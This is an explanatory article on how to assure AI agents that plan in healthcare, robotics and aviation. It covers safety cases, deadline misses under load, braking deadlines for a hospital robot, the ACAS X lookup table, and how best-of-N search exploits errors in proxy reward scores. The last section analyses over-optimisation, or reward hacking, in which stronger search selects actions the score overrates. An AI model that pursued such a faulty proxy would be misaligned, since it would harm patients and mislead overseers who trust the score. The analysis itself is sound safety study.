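# Assurance for AI Agents That Plan in Healthcare and Robotics

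## What planning agents do and what assurance means

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with or without a person approving each one. Some agents plan, which means that before acting they predict what each possible action would lead to and take the one that scores best. The action might be giving a dose of insulin or changing a treatment in a hospital, or steering a vehicle in a warehouse or on a road. Errors in any of these places can injure people, so hospitals, operators and regulators all face the question of what a developer must show before an agent that plans may make a consequential decision.

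### The planning loop

The planner is the part of an agent that compares actions, and it works in a loop. It estimates the current situation from information such as laboratory results or camera images. It then generates candidate actions, predicts the consequences of each and scores those consequences. The agent carries out the action with the best score, observes what happens and starts again.

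Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a learned model that takes a sepsis patient's current condition and a candidate treatment, and returns probabilities for the patient's next condition and later outcomes. An agent can try several doses on the model before it prescribes one. *Medical world models* (2026) divides the same work into constructing the patient's state, modelling how that state changes, and comparing simulated futures to guide treatment.

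A few terms recur in this field. The state is the description of the situation that the planner works from. An action is anything the agent can do next. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The reward is a number attached to each step, and the planner tries to make the total as large as possible. The horizon is the number of steps it looks ahead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods for making decisions in sequence, defines the value of a policy as the expected sum of its rewards. For a planner in state *s* with a horizon of *d* steps, the best action is therefore

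$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{d-1} R(s_t, a_t)\ \middle|\ s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

Here *R* is the reward for taking an action in a state, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. The later actions come from the best continuation the planner can find. The planner picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. Many versions also discount later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86.

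Health and safety enter this formula only through *R*, and the real world only through the estimated state and the predictions. A planner can therefore solve its problem perfectly and still choose a harmful action.

The horizon also affects the planner's choice. *Online Planning*, a textbook chapter on these methods, uses the example of a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. With a horizon of 10 seconds, the advice comes too late because aircraft respond slowly and the other aircraft's path is uncertain. A horizon of 20 seconds is better, though some warnings still come a little late. Extending the horizon beyond 40 seconds doesn't help, because pilots don't need advice that early. In medicine, a horizon that ends before a drug's side effect appears leaves the side effect out of the sum. Planners often add an estimate of the reward after the horizon, but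 then the choice also depends on that estimate.

### Why planners cannot check everything

The computation needed to plan grows quickly with the number of steps considered. With 5 possible actions at each step, there are 25 sequences of two steps and 5⁶ = 15,625 sequences of six. This count assumes that every action has one certain result. If each action could lead to any of three states, there would be 15 branches per step and about 11.4 million paths over six steps. In general, the work of a complete search grows as (number of states × number of actions) raised to the power of the planning horizon (the number of steps considered).

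Practical planners therefore leave most futures unexamined. They differ in which ones they look at.

Predictive control, common in robotics, plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first, observes the result and plans again. Each plan fixes the later actions without allowing for what the agent will learn along the way, which can lead to worse results. In a small example in *Reinforcement Learning*, the best fixed two-step plan earns 20 points, while a planner that can see the result of its first step before choosing the second is guaranteed 30. Replanning at every step reduces this loss.

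Tree search explores branching futures selectively. Its best-known form, Monte Carlo tree search, runs a set number of simulations from the current state and keeps an average score for each action. To decide which action to simulate next, it commonly picks the one with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where *Q* is the action's average score so far, *N(s,a)* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N(s)* is the number of trials of all actions in that state, and *c* sets the weight on exploration. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so it does not settle too early on the first good result. AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top human player at the board game Go, used this method.

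A simpler approach is to draw many samples and keep the best. *DiVeR* (2026) applies it to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. One model proposes *N* short sequences of movement, a second learned model (the verifier) scores each one, and the robot executes the highest-scoring sequence. The system doesn't need to simulate the future explicitly, because the verifier's score already includes an estimate of where each movement will lead. Extra samples help only if the verifier can identify the best one, as *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out.

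Language models can also use more computation before they answer. They may write out a long chain of reasoning, in which they consider and reject options, and they may combine this reasoning with a search. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) lists best-of-*N* sampling, tree search and beam search, which extends only the most promising partial answers. A verifier may score a complete answer or each step of the reasoning. Scoring complete answers takes less computation, but it may reveal a bad line of reasoning too late.

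Developers can combine these forms. A language model might propose treatments and test them on a learned model of the patient. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) warns that errors then compound across the two models, so an evaluation has to cover reasoning, simulation and action together.

All of these methods use decision-time compute, which is computation spent on a particular decision. The alternative is background planning, which *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as using a model to improve the agent while it is not interacting with the real environment. The agent can then act quickly on the policy it has learned. Decision-time planning is slower, but it can account for a new constraint, such as a newly discovered allergy, without retraining.

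### How a planner differs from a classifier

Many familiar medical AI tools are classifiers, such as a program that labels a photograph of a skin lesion as benign or cancerous. Testers can show the program images with known answers and count its mistakes. This kind of test is still useful for parts of a planning agent, but it misses several things about the agent as a whole.

The first is time, because a planner may need much longer for a hard case than for an easy one, whereas a typical image classifier does about the same amount of work on every picture. The patient's condition or the traffic changes while the agent plans, so a good action that misses its deadline may be useless or dangerous.

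A planner searches for actions with high scores. If the scoring model overrates a few bad actions, a search through many candidates is likely to find them. The scoring model's average error rate on ordinary cases can hide this problem.

An agent's behaviour also depends on how much computation it can do before acting. *Online Planning* gives an example from 2048, a puzzle game in which the player slides numbered tiles. After four simulations, the estimated scores are 88 for up, 72 for left, 44 for down and 36 for right. The fifth simulation tries up again and gets 44, which lowers the average for up to 66. A planner that stops after four simulations therefore chooses up, while one that stops after five chooses left, even though the game, the model and the scoring rule are the same. A faster chip or a busier server can therefore change what an agent does without any change to its software.

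Finally, safety often depends on a series of actions. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out requirements for a simulated delivery vehicle that crosses an area with unsafe zones. A short time in a zone is tolerable, but around 20 time steps in total could put the goods at substantial risk. No single step breaks that limit, so a tester who judges steps one at a time would miss the violation. The vehicle follows a learned policy, but the same difficulty applies to an agent that plans.

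### Assurance, hazard analysis and safety cases

Assurance is the process of justifying a claim that a system will not cause certain harms, or will do so only very rarely. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish it from general work to make systems more reliable, because assurance also requires a reasoned argument that failures will stay below some limit.

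Assurance starts with hazards, which are circumstances with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. A hazard analysis systematically lists the ways a system could contribute to harm, with measures against each. In one widely used method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), analysts apply a set of guidewords to each part of a system to ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. They must also look for harmful interactions between components that each work as intended. Every safeguard needs the same analysis, because even a fire suppression system can fail.

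A safety case brings the results together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It contains claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and arguments that connect the two.

An insulin calculator that does no planning is a simple example of how this works. In *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)*, Aftab (2025) built the calculator as a prototype chatbot for people with gestational diabetes, which emerges during pregnancy. The chatbot asks for the patient's weight and stage of pregnancy, then multiplies the weight in kilograms by 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the trimester.

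A patient who weighs 70 kilograms in the third trimester would get a total of 63 units of insulin a day. But suppose the patient types 154, the same weight in pounds, and the software reads it as kilograms. The answer becomes about 139 units, more than twice the intended dose. The multiplication is correct, but the input is wrong. Aftab found this error by applying the guideword "other than" to the message that contains the patient's weight, and rated its possible consequences as catastrophic. Part of the resulting safety case looks like this, in simplified form:

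| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The risk of an incorrect insulin dose is acceptably low. |
| Argument | Several safeguards control the risk: the chatbot asks for kilograms, the patient confirms the values, and the calculation rejects implausible ones. |
| Evidence | A test report shows that the calculation rejects values outside the plausible range. A second report gives the accuracy of the language component. |
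| Still open | The chatbot can recognise when it may have misunderstood the patient. |

The last row matters because some adults weigh 154 kilograms, and a check for implausible values could therefore miss the error. Aftab left the claim about uncertainty open because the prototype had no mechanism to support it, so readers of the safety case can see what is missing.

Some safety cases record such weaknesses more formally. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a coding agent. The case lists defeaters, which state what could undo a claim, and warrants, which are the conditions on which each step of the argument depends. A safety case for one decision may not help with another, and this one supports a decision about whether to fund further work. It does not argue that the agent is ready for use.

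### What a safety case for a planner must support

The top claim for a planning agent is that it is safe enough for its intended use, meaning a particular purpose, group of users and setting. The differences between planners and classifiers suggest five claims that have to stand beneath it:

1. The agent acts in time. The evidence should cover its slowest decisions as well as the average, and should show what happens if the planner has not finished by the deadline.
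2. The planner aims at the right outcome. A high score has to mean a good result for the patient or a safe movement of the machine, including for the unusual actions that a long search can turn up.
3. Harm stays within limits when the planner is wrong. A separate check, a safe fallback action or a person who can step in may provide that limit. Many robots can simply stop, but stopping a patient's treatment may itself cause harm.
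4. Developers have tested the agent enough, under conditions that match real use. These include the computing budget as well as the patients or surroundings. For very rare failures, Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient, so the case also needs evidence about the system's design.
5. The other claims remain valid after changes. A software update, a new group of patients or a different warehouse can all undermine earlier evidence, because predictions from past performance assume that the future will be similar.

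These claims can conflict. For example, cutting a search short may be the easiest way to meet a deadline, but the agent may then choose different actions. Test results from the longer search would then no longer show how the agent behaves.

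## Time limits: acting while the planner is still computing

The first claim in a planner's safety case is that the agent acts in time. A planner misses its deadline when its latency, the time from receiving the information to having an action ready, exceeds the time available. A developer therefore has to estimate how often this happens.

### Why average latency misleads

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) tested language models on decisions from a simulated automated laboratory, where the experiment continues while the model reasons. In the main studies, Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had to accept or reject a sample. If its answer came late, the laboratory software rejected the sample.

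When the model reasoned before answering, its median latency was 2.06 seconds, and only 54.5% of its answers met a deadline of 2.1 seconds. Half of all answers take longer than the median, so a deadline just above the median is missed nearly half the time.

Even much smaller miss rates can matter when an agent decides often. Suppose an agent adjusts an insulin pump every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If 1% of its decisions are late, it misses about three deadlines a day. The misses may also cluster, because a busy server slows many answers at once.

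Whether an answer meets its deadline also depends on when the clock starts. Barazandeh and colleagues first timed each answer from when the software sent the request, then repeated the study, timing from when the measurement became available. Preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds, which alone made at least 96.5% of answers miss the 2.1-second deadline, even when the model answered without reasoning. In a hospital, the equivalent clock would start when a nurse draws a blood sample, since the patient's condition can change before the result reaches the agent.

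Late answers can also be more valuable than on-time ones. In a further test on 1,200 new decisions, the researchers recorded when each answer arrived and worked out which would have met the deadline. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point and accepting a bad one lost 1. The on-time answers gained an average of 0.05 points over rejecting the sample, and the late ones gained 0.25. The model was free to reason, but 96% of the on-time answers involved no reasoning.

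An evaluation that reports speed and quality separately will miss this. About 45% of answers were on time, and the average answer was worth 0.16 points, so multiplying the two predicts a gain of 0.073 per decision. The answers that arrived in time delivered only 0.023. If every answer is usable, the size of the error is

$$\text{predicted gain} - \text{delivered gain} = t\,(1-t)\,(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{on time}})$$

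where *t* is the share of answers that arrive in time and *v* is the average value of each group. The error disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable. When the researchers compared only similar cases, the prediction was still about twice the delivered gain. A repeat on 300 new decisions again found that late answers were worth more. These were artificial decisions with a known best answer, and the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of difficulty, since hard cases may be both slower and more valuable.

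In the same study, stronger models slowed down most on hard cases. Claude Opus 5.5's median latency rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 1.3 to 10.2. A test set of mostly easy cases would therefore understate how long these models take on hard ones. The best model depended on the deadline. Opus's answers were worth 0.454 points per decision if all of them counted, but only 0.047 with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, while a weaker model that answered without reasoning scored 0.284.

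To measure the effect of computing load, Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a single graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. The processor's total output tripled, but each answer took longer, and the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Latency tests therefore need to include the heaviest load the agent will face.

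### How much time there is

In robotics and aviation, there are often only seconds to plan. An aircraft collision-avoidance system described below updates its advice every second and is most active in the last minute before a possible collision. Some laboratory work is similarly urgent. Barazandeh and colleagues cite a chemical reaction that must be stopped after 35 seconds.

The time available for medical decisions varies more widely. In a cardiac arrest, a delay of even a minute or two can be fatal. Automated insulin systems typically receive a new glucose reading every few minutes, and the insulin they give keeps working for hours, so a short delay usually matters less than a wrong dose. Doctors often review a sepsis treatment plan over hours, although a sudden fall in blood pressure needs a response within minutes. An agent that reasons for a minute could therefore help plan sepsis care,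 but it would be too slow to steer around a pedestrian.

The planner's computation may also be only a small part of the delay in a hospital. Staff have to take samples, wait for results, approve a treatment and prepare the drug. Meanwhile, the previous decision stays in effect. An infusion pump, for example, continues at its last rate until someone or something changes it, even if that rate is no longer right.

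### Agents in games that do not wait

Most tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model computes. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that keep running, in which the player crosses a road, steers a snake towards food, or cooks with a partner. Each game advances whenever the model has generated a set number of tokens (pieces of text), whether or not it has chosen an action. If it hasn't, the game applies a default action, such as continuing in the same direction.

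The study compared three kinds of agent, all built from DeepSeek models. A reactive agent chose a move within each time step. A planning agent reasoned for as long as it needed, then carried out a sequence of moves. AgileThinker ran two models at once. One planned without interruption, while the other read the first model's unfinished reasoning and chose a move before each step ended. Each agent played 32 times per setting, and scores ranged from 0 to 1.

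| Change in conditions | Reactive | Planning | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| From easy to hard games, at 8,000 tokens per step | 0.89 to 0.15 | – | 0.88 to 0.50 |
| From 32,000 to 4,000 tokens per step, at medium difficulty | little change | 0.92 to 0.05 | 0.90 to 0.58 |

The planning agent failed under time pressure because it followed plans for situations that had already passed. In one game it correctly worked out that the nearest food was a trap, but the snake kept moving while it reasoned and hit a wall. Cutting off the reasoning at the deadline didn't help, and the planning agent then scored worse than the reactive agent. AgileThinker did better than either, but its score still dropped a lot, to 0.58.

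The researchers also ran the games in real time, with similar results. Each step lasted six minutes because the models took that long to generate about 8,000 tokens. Faster models would shorten the steps, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether the same design would work for a robot that has to react in a second.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, on two games that continued while it reasoned. The model received new observations as it reasoned, and the time allowed per step, measured in tokens, shrank during training from 1,600 to the final limit. The researchers wanted the model to learn when to think longer and when to act.

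They separated two kinds of failure. In a logic error, the agent makes a bad move. In a real-time error, it fails because it did nothing, for example when a car hits it while it is still thinking. The table gives the results for a road-crossing task that the models hadn't practised, at the tightest limit of 50 tokens per step.

| Training method | Logic errors | Real-time errors | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
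| The game waits for the model | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed limit on reasoning for each move | 75.8% | 0% | 24.2% |
| The game continues, with the three changes above | 11.7% | 19.0% | 69.3% |

The first model lost every game despite making no logic errors. A test that paused the game would have rated it highly. The second model always acted in time but usually chose bad actions, so evidence that it acted on time would have been just as misleading on its own. Even the best method lost about three games in ten. It also depends on slowing down the world at the start of training, which Schneider and colleagues note is impossible outside a simulator.

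### Staleness deadlines

None of these agents has a guarantee about what happens if the model is slow. Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, provides a limited one for a robot that moves among people. The simulated robot drives through a building while a language model interprets one message, either a sign that closes a corridor or a delivery request whose destination the model has to infer. The robot already has a route, but the model's answer may show that the route is wrong. Reasoning can take most of a minute on the robot's own computer, and the route becomes less safe as people move away from where they were when the robot last checked the route.

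Iqbal's method calculates how long the robot can keep going before it has to brake:

1. The robot considers 51 times at which it could start to brake: immediately, after 0.2 seconds, after 0.4 seconds and so on up to 10 seconds.
2. For each one, it predicts its path if it follows the old route until then and brakes to a stop.
3. It adds a margin around this path, because its real movement may differ from the prediction. It also draws a disc around each pedestrian's predicted position. The discs grow with time, as predictions further ahead are less certain.
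4. It rules out every braking time for which the widened path would touch a disc or come too close to a wall while the robot is moving. The latest time that remains is the deadline, *T*<sub>safe</sub>.
5. A clock starts the brakes at *T*<sub>safe</sub>, unless a new plan has passed the same check by then. If every braking time fails the check, the robot brakes at once.

In symbols,

$$T_{\text{safe}} = \max\left\{ s \in \mathcal{S} :\ h^{w}(\bar{x}_s(\tau)) - \Delta_s(\tau) \ge \varphi \ \text{ and }\ h^{p}_{\tau}(\bar{x}_s(\tau)) - \Delta_s(\tau) \ge 0 \ \text{ at every checked } \tau \text{ while moving} \right\}$$

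Here *s* is a possible braking time from the set 𝒮, and x̄<sub>s</sub>(τ) is the robot's predicted state at time τ if it brakes at *s*. The functions *h*<sup>w</sup> and *h*<sup>p</sup> give the robot's clearance from walls and from the pedestrian discs, and Δ is the margin for the robot's own deviation. The wall limit φ is normally zero and is negative only if the robot starts too close to a wall, so that the robot can still move away.

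Suppose the margin is 30 centimetres. Braking after 4 seconds would leave at least 50 centimetres between the robot and the nearest disc, so that time passes the check. Braking after 4.2 seconds would leave only 25 centimetres, so that time fails. If all later times fail too, *T*<sub>safe</sub> is 4 seconds.

The sizes of the discs and the margin come from a statistical method called conformal prediction. Iqbal simulated many scenes, recorded the largest prediction error in each, and chose a disc size that covered this error in all but a fraction δ of the scenes. The margin for the robot's own movement was set in the same way, leaving out a fraction ζ. In a new scene of the same kind, both hold with a probability of at least 1 − δ − ζ. If δ and ζ were each 5%, that probability would be at least 90%. A stricter method would cover everywhere a pedestrian could walk, but over most of a minute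 that area would fill the corridor and the robot could never move.

The clock triggers the brakes whether or not the language model has answered, so this argument doesn't require a limit on how long the model takes. It assumes that real pedestrians behave like the simulated ones, so it would need new calibration data to cover people who run or who push beds down a hospital corridor.

When the answer arrives, the robot can't adopt the new route immediately, because checking it also takes time. It schedules the change after a fixed delay, estimates the range of positions it could be in by then, and checks the route from the corners of that range. If the check finishes too late or fails, the old deadline still applies.

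#### What the simulations found

Iqbal recorded answers from Qwen3-4B and replayed them at three speeds, called inference profiles. These were 39 tokens per second on a desktop graphics processor, 10 on an idle Jetson AGX Orin (a computer made for robots), and 5.9 on the same computer while it processed 30 frames per second for perception. Iqbal tested seven policies for limiting how long the model could reason. Four used a fixed limit, and three set one for each message. Each policy was run on 1,500 missions for every combination of task and speed, or 63,000 missions in all. Two follow-up policies brought the total to 81,000.

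When the model answered immediately, the robot made a wrong decision in 25% of missions with signs and 37% of missions with deliveries. Full reasoning reduced these rates to 1% and 2%. The robot also saved time by driving until the deadline instead of stopping whenever the model was reasoning. With a limit of 256 tokens on the desktop processor, this cut the number of late missions with signs by 64%.

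The robot never hit a wall or a person while it was moving. But in 23% of the 63,000 missions, simulated pedestrians, who never gave way, walked into the robot after it had stopped. These contacts didn't count against a policy's safety target, which covered only collisions and close calls while the robot was moving. Real people would usually walk around a stationary robot, but a hospital would still need to know how often the robot blocks a corridor, and a safety case that left out these contacts would be incomplete.

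To pass, a policy had to show that its risk was below 3% for close calls, 5% for wrong decisions and 10% for late arrivals. An observed rate just under the target isn't enough, because a bad policy can have a lucky run. Iqbal therefore used an exact binomial test. If a policy's true risk were equal to the target γ, the probability of seeing *n* or fewer failures in *N* missions would be

$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{N}{k}\gamma^k(1-\gamma)^{N-k}$$

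A small *p* is evidence that the true risk is below the target. To limit the chance of a false pass to 5% across all the policies for a task and speed, Iqbal divided 0.05 by nine and required *p* to be at most 0.0056.

With a 5% risk, 1,500 missions would produce 75 wrong decisions on average. A policy passes with 53 wrong decisions (*p* ≈ 0.0039) but fails with 54 (*p* ≈ 0.0057), so the observed rate must be about 3.5% or lower to support a claim that the true risk is below 5%. By the same calculation, a policy can have up to 120 late arrivals, or 8%, against the 10% target.

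With immediate answers, the planner made too many wrong decisions to meet the target at any speed. Full reasoning passed on the desktop and on the idle robot computer, but under load it made too many missions late. For signs, only a fixed limit of 256 tokens still passed under load. For deliveries, the three policies that chose a limit for each message all passed, and they nearly always chose 640 tokens. A developer who tested full reasoning only on an idle computer would have approved a policy that fails when the cameras are on.

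Iqbal also ran 600 missions in which the robot's computer ran the language model live and controlled the simulated robot in real time. Average reasoning time ranged from 26 seconds for signs on the idle computer to 93 seconds for deliveries under load. A single check searches at most 10 seconds ahead for a time to brake, so the robot may have to stand still for much of such a wait. Pedestrians walked into the robot in 32% of live missions, and new routes failed the timed check two to seven times as often as in the replays. The replays were better at predicting wrong decisions, close calls and late arrivals. The live run and the replay agreed on all three in 24 of the 32 missions where either recorded at least one.

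### Planning in advance: the ACAS X table

A system can also meet a deadline by planning beforehand, as ACAS X does. ACAS X warns pilots of an imminent collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its predecessor, TCAS, projects the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and applies a large set of handwritten rules. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain that even small changes to those rules can have hard-to-predict effects. ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers.

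#### What is computed on the ground

The version for large airliners describes an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advice. The system can either give advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", or give none. Designers set a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for giving advice, strengthening it or reversing it. A probability model describes how the other aircraft might move and how quickly the pilot might respond.

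A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision, using a method called dynamic programming. For each state *s* and action *a*, it calculates

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where *R* is the immediate reward (here usually a penalty) and *P* is the probability of each next state *s′*. The scores for the next moment are already known, so each step needs only a weighted average. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, reported that the calculation took about 10 minutes on one processor thread of a desktop computer. It used up to 10 million states and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. The number of possible paths through those states is larger than the number of particles in the universe, but the method doesn't have to list them.

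#### What happens in flight

Once per second, the system estimates the current state from its sensors. Because the sensors are imperfect, the estimate is a set of possible states with probabilities *b(s)*. The system looks up the scores for each possible state, interpolates between table entries where necessary, and picks the action with the best average:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a)$$

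Suppose there is an 80% chance that the other aircraft will pass above and a 20% chance that it will pass below. If descending scores −2 in the first case and −40 in the second, its average score is −9.6. If climbing scores −40 in the first case and −2 in the second, its average is −32.4, so the system chooses to descend. This takes little computation, and the amount hardly varies between easy and difficult encounters. The demanding computation, which compares possible futures, is already done, so it is much simpler to show that the system will meet its deadline.

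The system still makes some adjustments during flight. For example, it adds penalties to the scores to discourage descents near the ground or to keep two aircraft from both climbing.

#### What engineers can check

A finished table stays the same until someone replaces it, so engineers can examine it before any aircraft uses it. Plots of the best action in each state revealed behaviour that surprised experts on the older system. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X may wait before giving advice, because it will soon be clearer which one will end up higher.

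Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, went further with a development version. They used a computer-checked proof to define regions in which a given piece of advice would prevent a near collision, then compared the table's advice with these regions at all 648 billion combinations of its grid values. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster of ten computers.

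The comparison found billions of states in which the first advice didn't guarantee safety but another option did. In many of these, the system could still avoid a collision by changing its advice later. After allowing for one change, between 32 million and 899 million states remained, depending on how the pilot was assumed to react. Not all of them were dangerous, because the proof's conditions are stricter than necessary. The developers used examples from both groups for stress tests.

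The proof assumes that the aircraft's positions are known perfectly and that the other aircraft's vertical speed is constant, and the comparison gives no guarantee for states between the grid values. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), an earlier analysis was limited because it assumed that the other aircraft moved at random.

Engineers therefore combined such checks with simulations and flights. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of repeated testing and tuning, 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft, and a nine-month trial across the United States. The trial still led to changes in the alerts and in the software that tracks other aircraft. The EU rule published on EUR-Lex (2025) now allows larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa, the new system's version for airliners, or the latest version of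 the older system's logic.

#### What is lost

A table reflects only the situations and goals its designers put into the model. In simulations from 2012, ACAS X cut the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts overall. But it gave 38% more alerts when aircraft approached parallel runways. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the model used to compute the table didn't explicitly include these approaches.

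The table also has to be small. Each new variable with 10 possible values would make it 10 times larger, so adding six would turn 300 megabytes into 300 terabytes. ACAS X limits the number of variables by combining all the horizontal information into a single time value. When several aircraft are nearby, it scores each action separately for each aircraft and chooses the action whose worst score is best. This is simpler than planning for all the aircraft together.

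This is a serious obstacle in medicine. If a doctor had 20 measurements of a sepsis patient, each recorded only as low, normal or high, there would be 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible states. Hospital records could not provide reliable probabilities for most of them. A table also could not list every way of wording a corridor sign, which is why Iqbal's robot needs a language model.

Planning in advance can still cover part of a problem. While a lab processes a blood test, an agent could prepare one response each for a high, normal and low result and have a doctor check all three. The right response would be ready when the result arrives, and the agent would need to plan under time pressure only if something else had changed.

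## Reward signals: why more search can exploit a faulty score

An agent that meets every deadline can still pursue the wrong objective. Planners rarely have direct access to the outcome people care about, so they maximise a proxy reward, a measurable or learned score that stands in for it. A treatment planner might score predicted blood pressure because survival takes weeks to observe. A delivery robot might score its speed and its distance from people.

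Every proxy score is wrong in some cases, and a harder search is more likely to find them. Past a certain point, the score can keep rising while the true outcome stops improving or gets worse. This is called over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in 2023. It is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone starts to optimise it.

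### How choosing the highest score also chooses errors

Suppose a planner compares *N* candidate actions. Each has a true value *V*, and the score *U* adds an error *X*:

$$U = V + X$$

Let *V* and *X* be independent, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The errors average zero, so the score is right on average across all candidates.

The planner, however, picks the candidate with the highest *U* rather than an average one, and a high *U* can come from a high true value or a large positive error. Since *V* and *X* have the same distribution, each accounts for half of the score on average, so a candidate that scores 3 has an expected true value of 1.5.

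Let *e*<sub>N</sub> be the expected largest value among *N* standard normal draws. *U* has a standard deviation of √2, so the top score averages √2 × *e*<sub>N</sub>, and half of that is error:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{selected}}] = \mathbb{E}[X_{\text{selected}}] = \frac{e_N}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Candidates | Average top score | True value of the selected action | Amount by which the score overstates it | True value if the score had no error |
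|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

More search still helps in this example because the true value keeps rising, but the amount by which the score overstates that value grows just as fast. If a hospital let an agent act alone whenever its score exceeded some threshold, longer searches would pass the threshold more often, partly because of larger errors in the score.

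### Why rare, large errors are worse

Normally distributed errors are rarely far from zero. Suppose instead that a score is exactly right, except that a fault adds 10 points to an average of one candidate in 1,000. The expected true value of the selected action is 1.52 with 10 candidates and 2.27 with 100, but only 1.37 with 1,000. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the fault. If one does, the planner picks a faulty candidate whether or not the action is good.

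An ordinary accuracy test would miss this. On randomly chosen candidates, the faulty score has a correlation of 0.95 with the true value, compared with 0.71 for the score in the table. Yet with 1,000 candidates, the faulty score produces much worse choices.

Whether selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the true value depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for two cases in which the error is independent of the true value. If large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a normal distribution, and the true value has no upper limit, then selecting for higher scores raises the true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not so rare, the true value eventually falls back to that of a randomly chosen candidate. This happens because an extremely high score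 is then almost always the result of one huge error, and so is almost no evidence of the action's true value.

In between, the selected action's true value can level off as the planner tries more candidates. If the candidates' true values follow a standard normal distribution and the chance of an error above *x* shrinks in proportion to e<sup>−x</sup>, the selected action's true value approaches 1 on average.

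Errors that depend on the true value can do more damage. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which selecting harder for a high score lowers the true value without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open-source reward models for language were consistent with light tails, but they expect the errors of real reward models to depend on the true value.

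Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate where the turn comes when answers are either right or wrong. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores. If right answers have the higher average score but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with *N* and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

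$$n^\star = e^{\frac{1}{2}(g/h)^2}$$

where *g* is the difference between the two groups' average scores and *h* is the difference between their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this is about 260 candidates. If the standard deviations differ by 0.4, it is only 23. A developer would therefore need to know the spread of the wrong answers' scores quite precisely to set a safe limit this way.

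### How far best-of-*N* can move from the original policy

Best-of-*N* selection can only choose among actions that the original policy proposes, which limits how much it can change an agent's behaviour. Researchers usually measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the selected actions have the same probabilities as the original ones and grows as they differ. For best-of-*N*,

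$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The limit grows slowly, from 1.40 for 10 candidates to 3.62 for 100 and 5.91 for 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula gives an upper limit on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. For example, if a policy has only two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the policy rarely produces the same output twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the result to a wider class of models, including those with continuous outputs.

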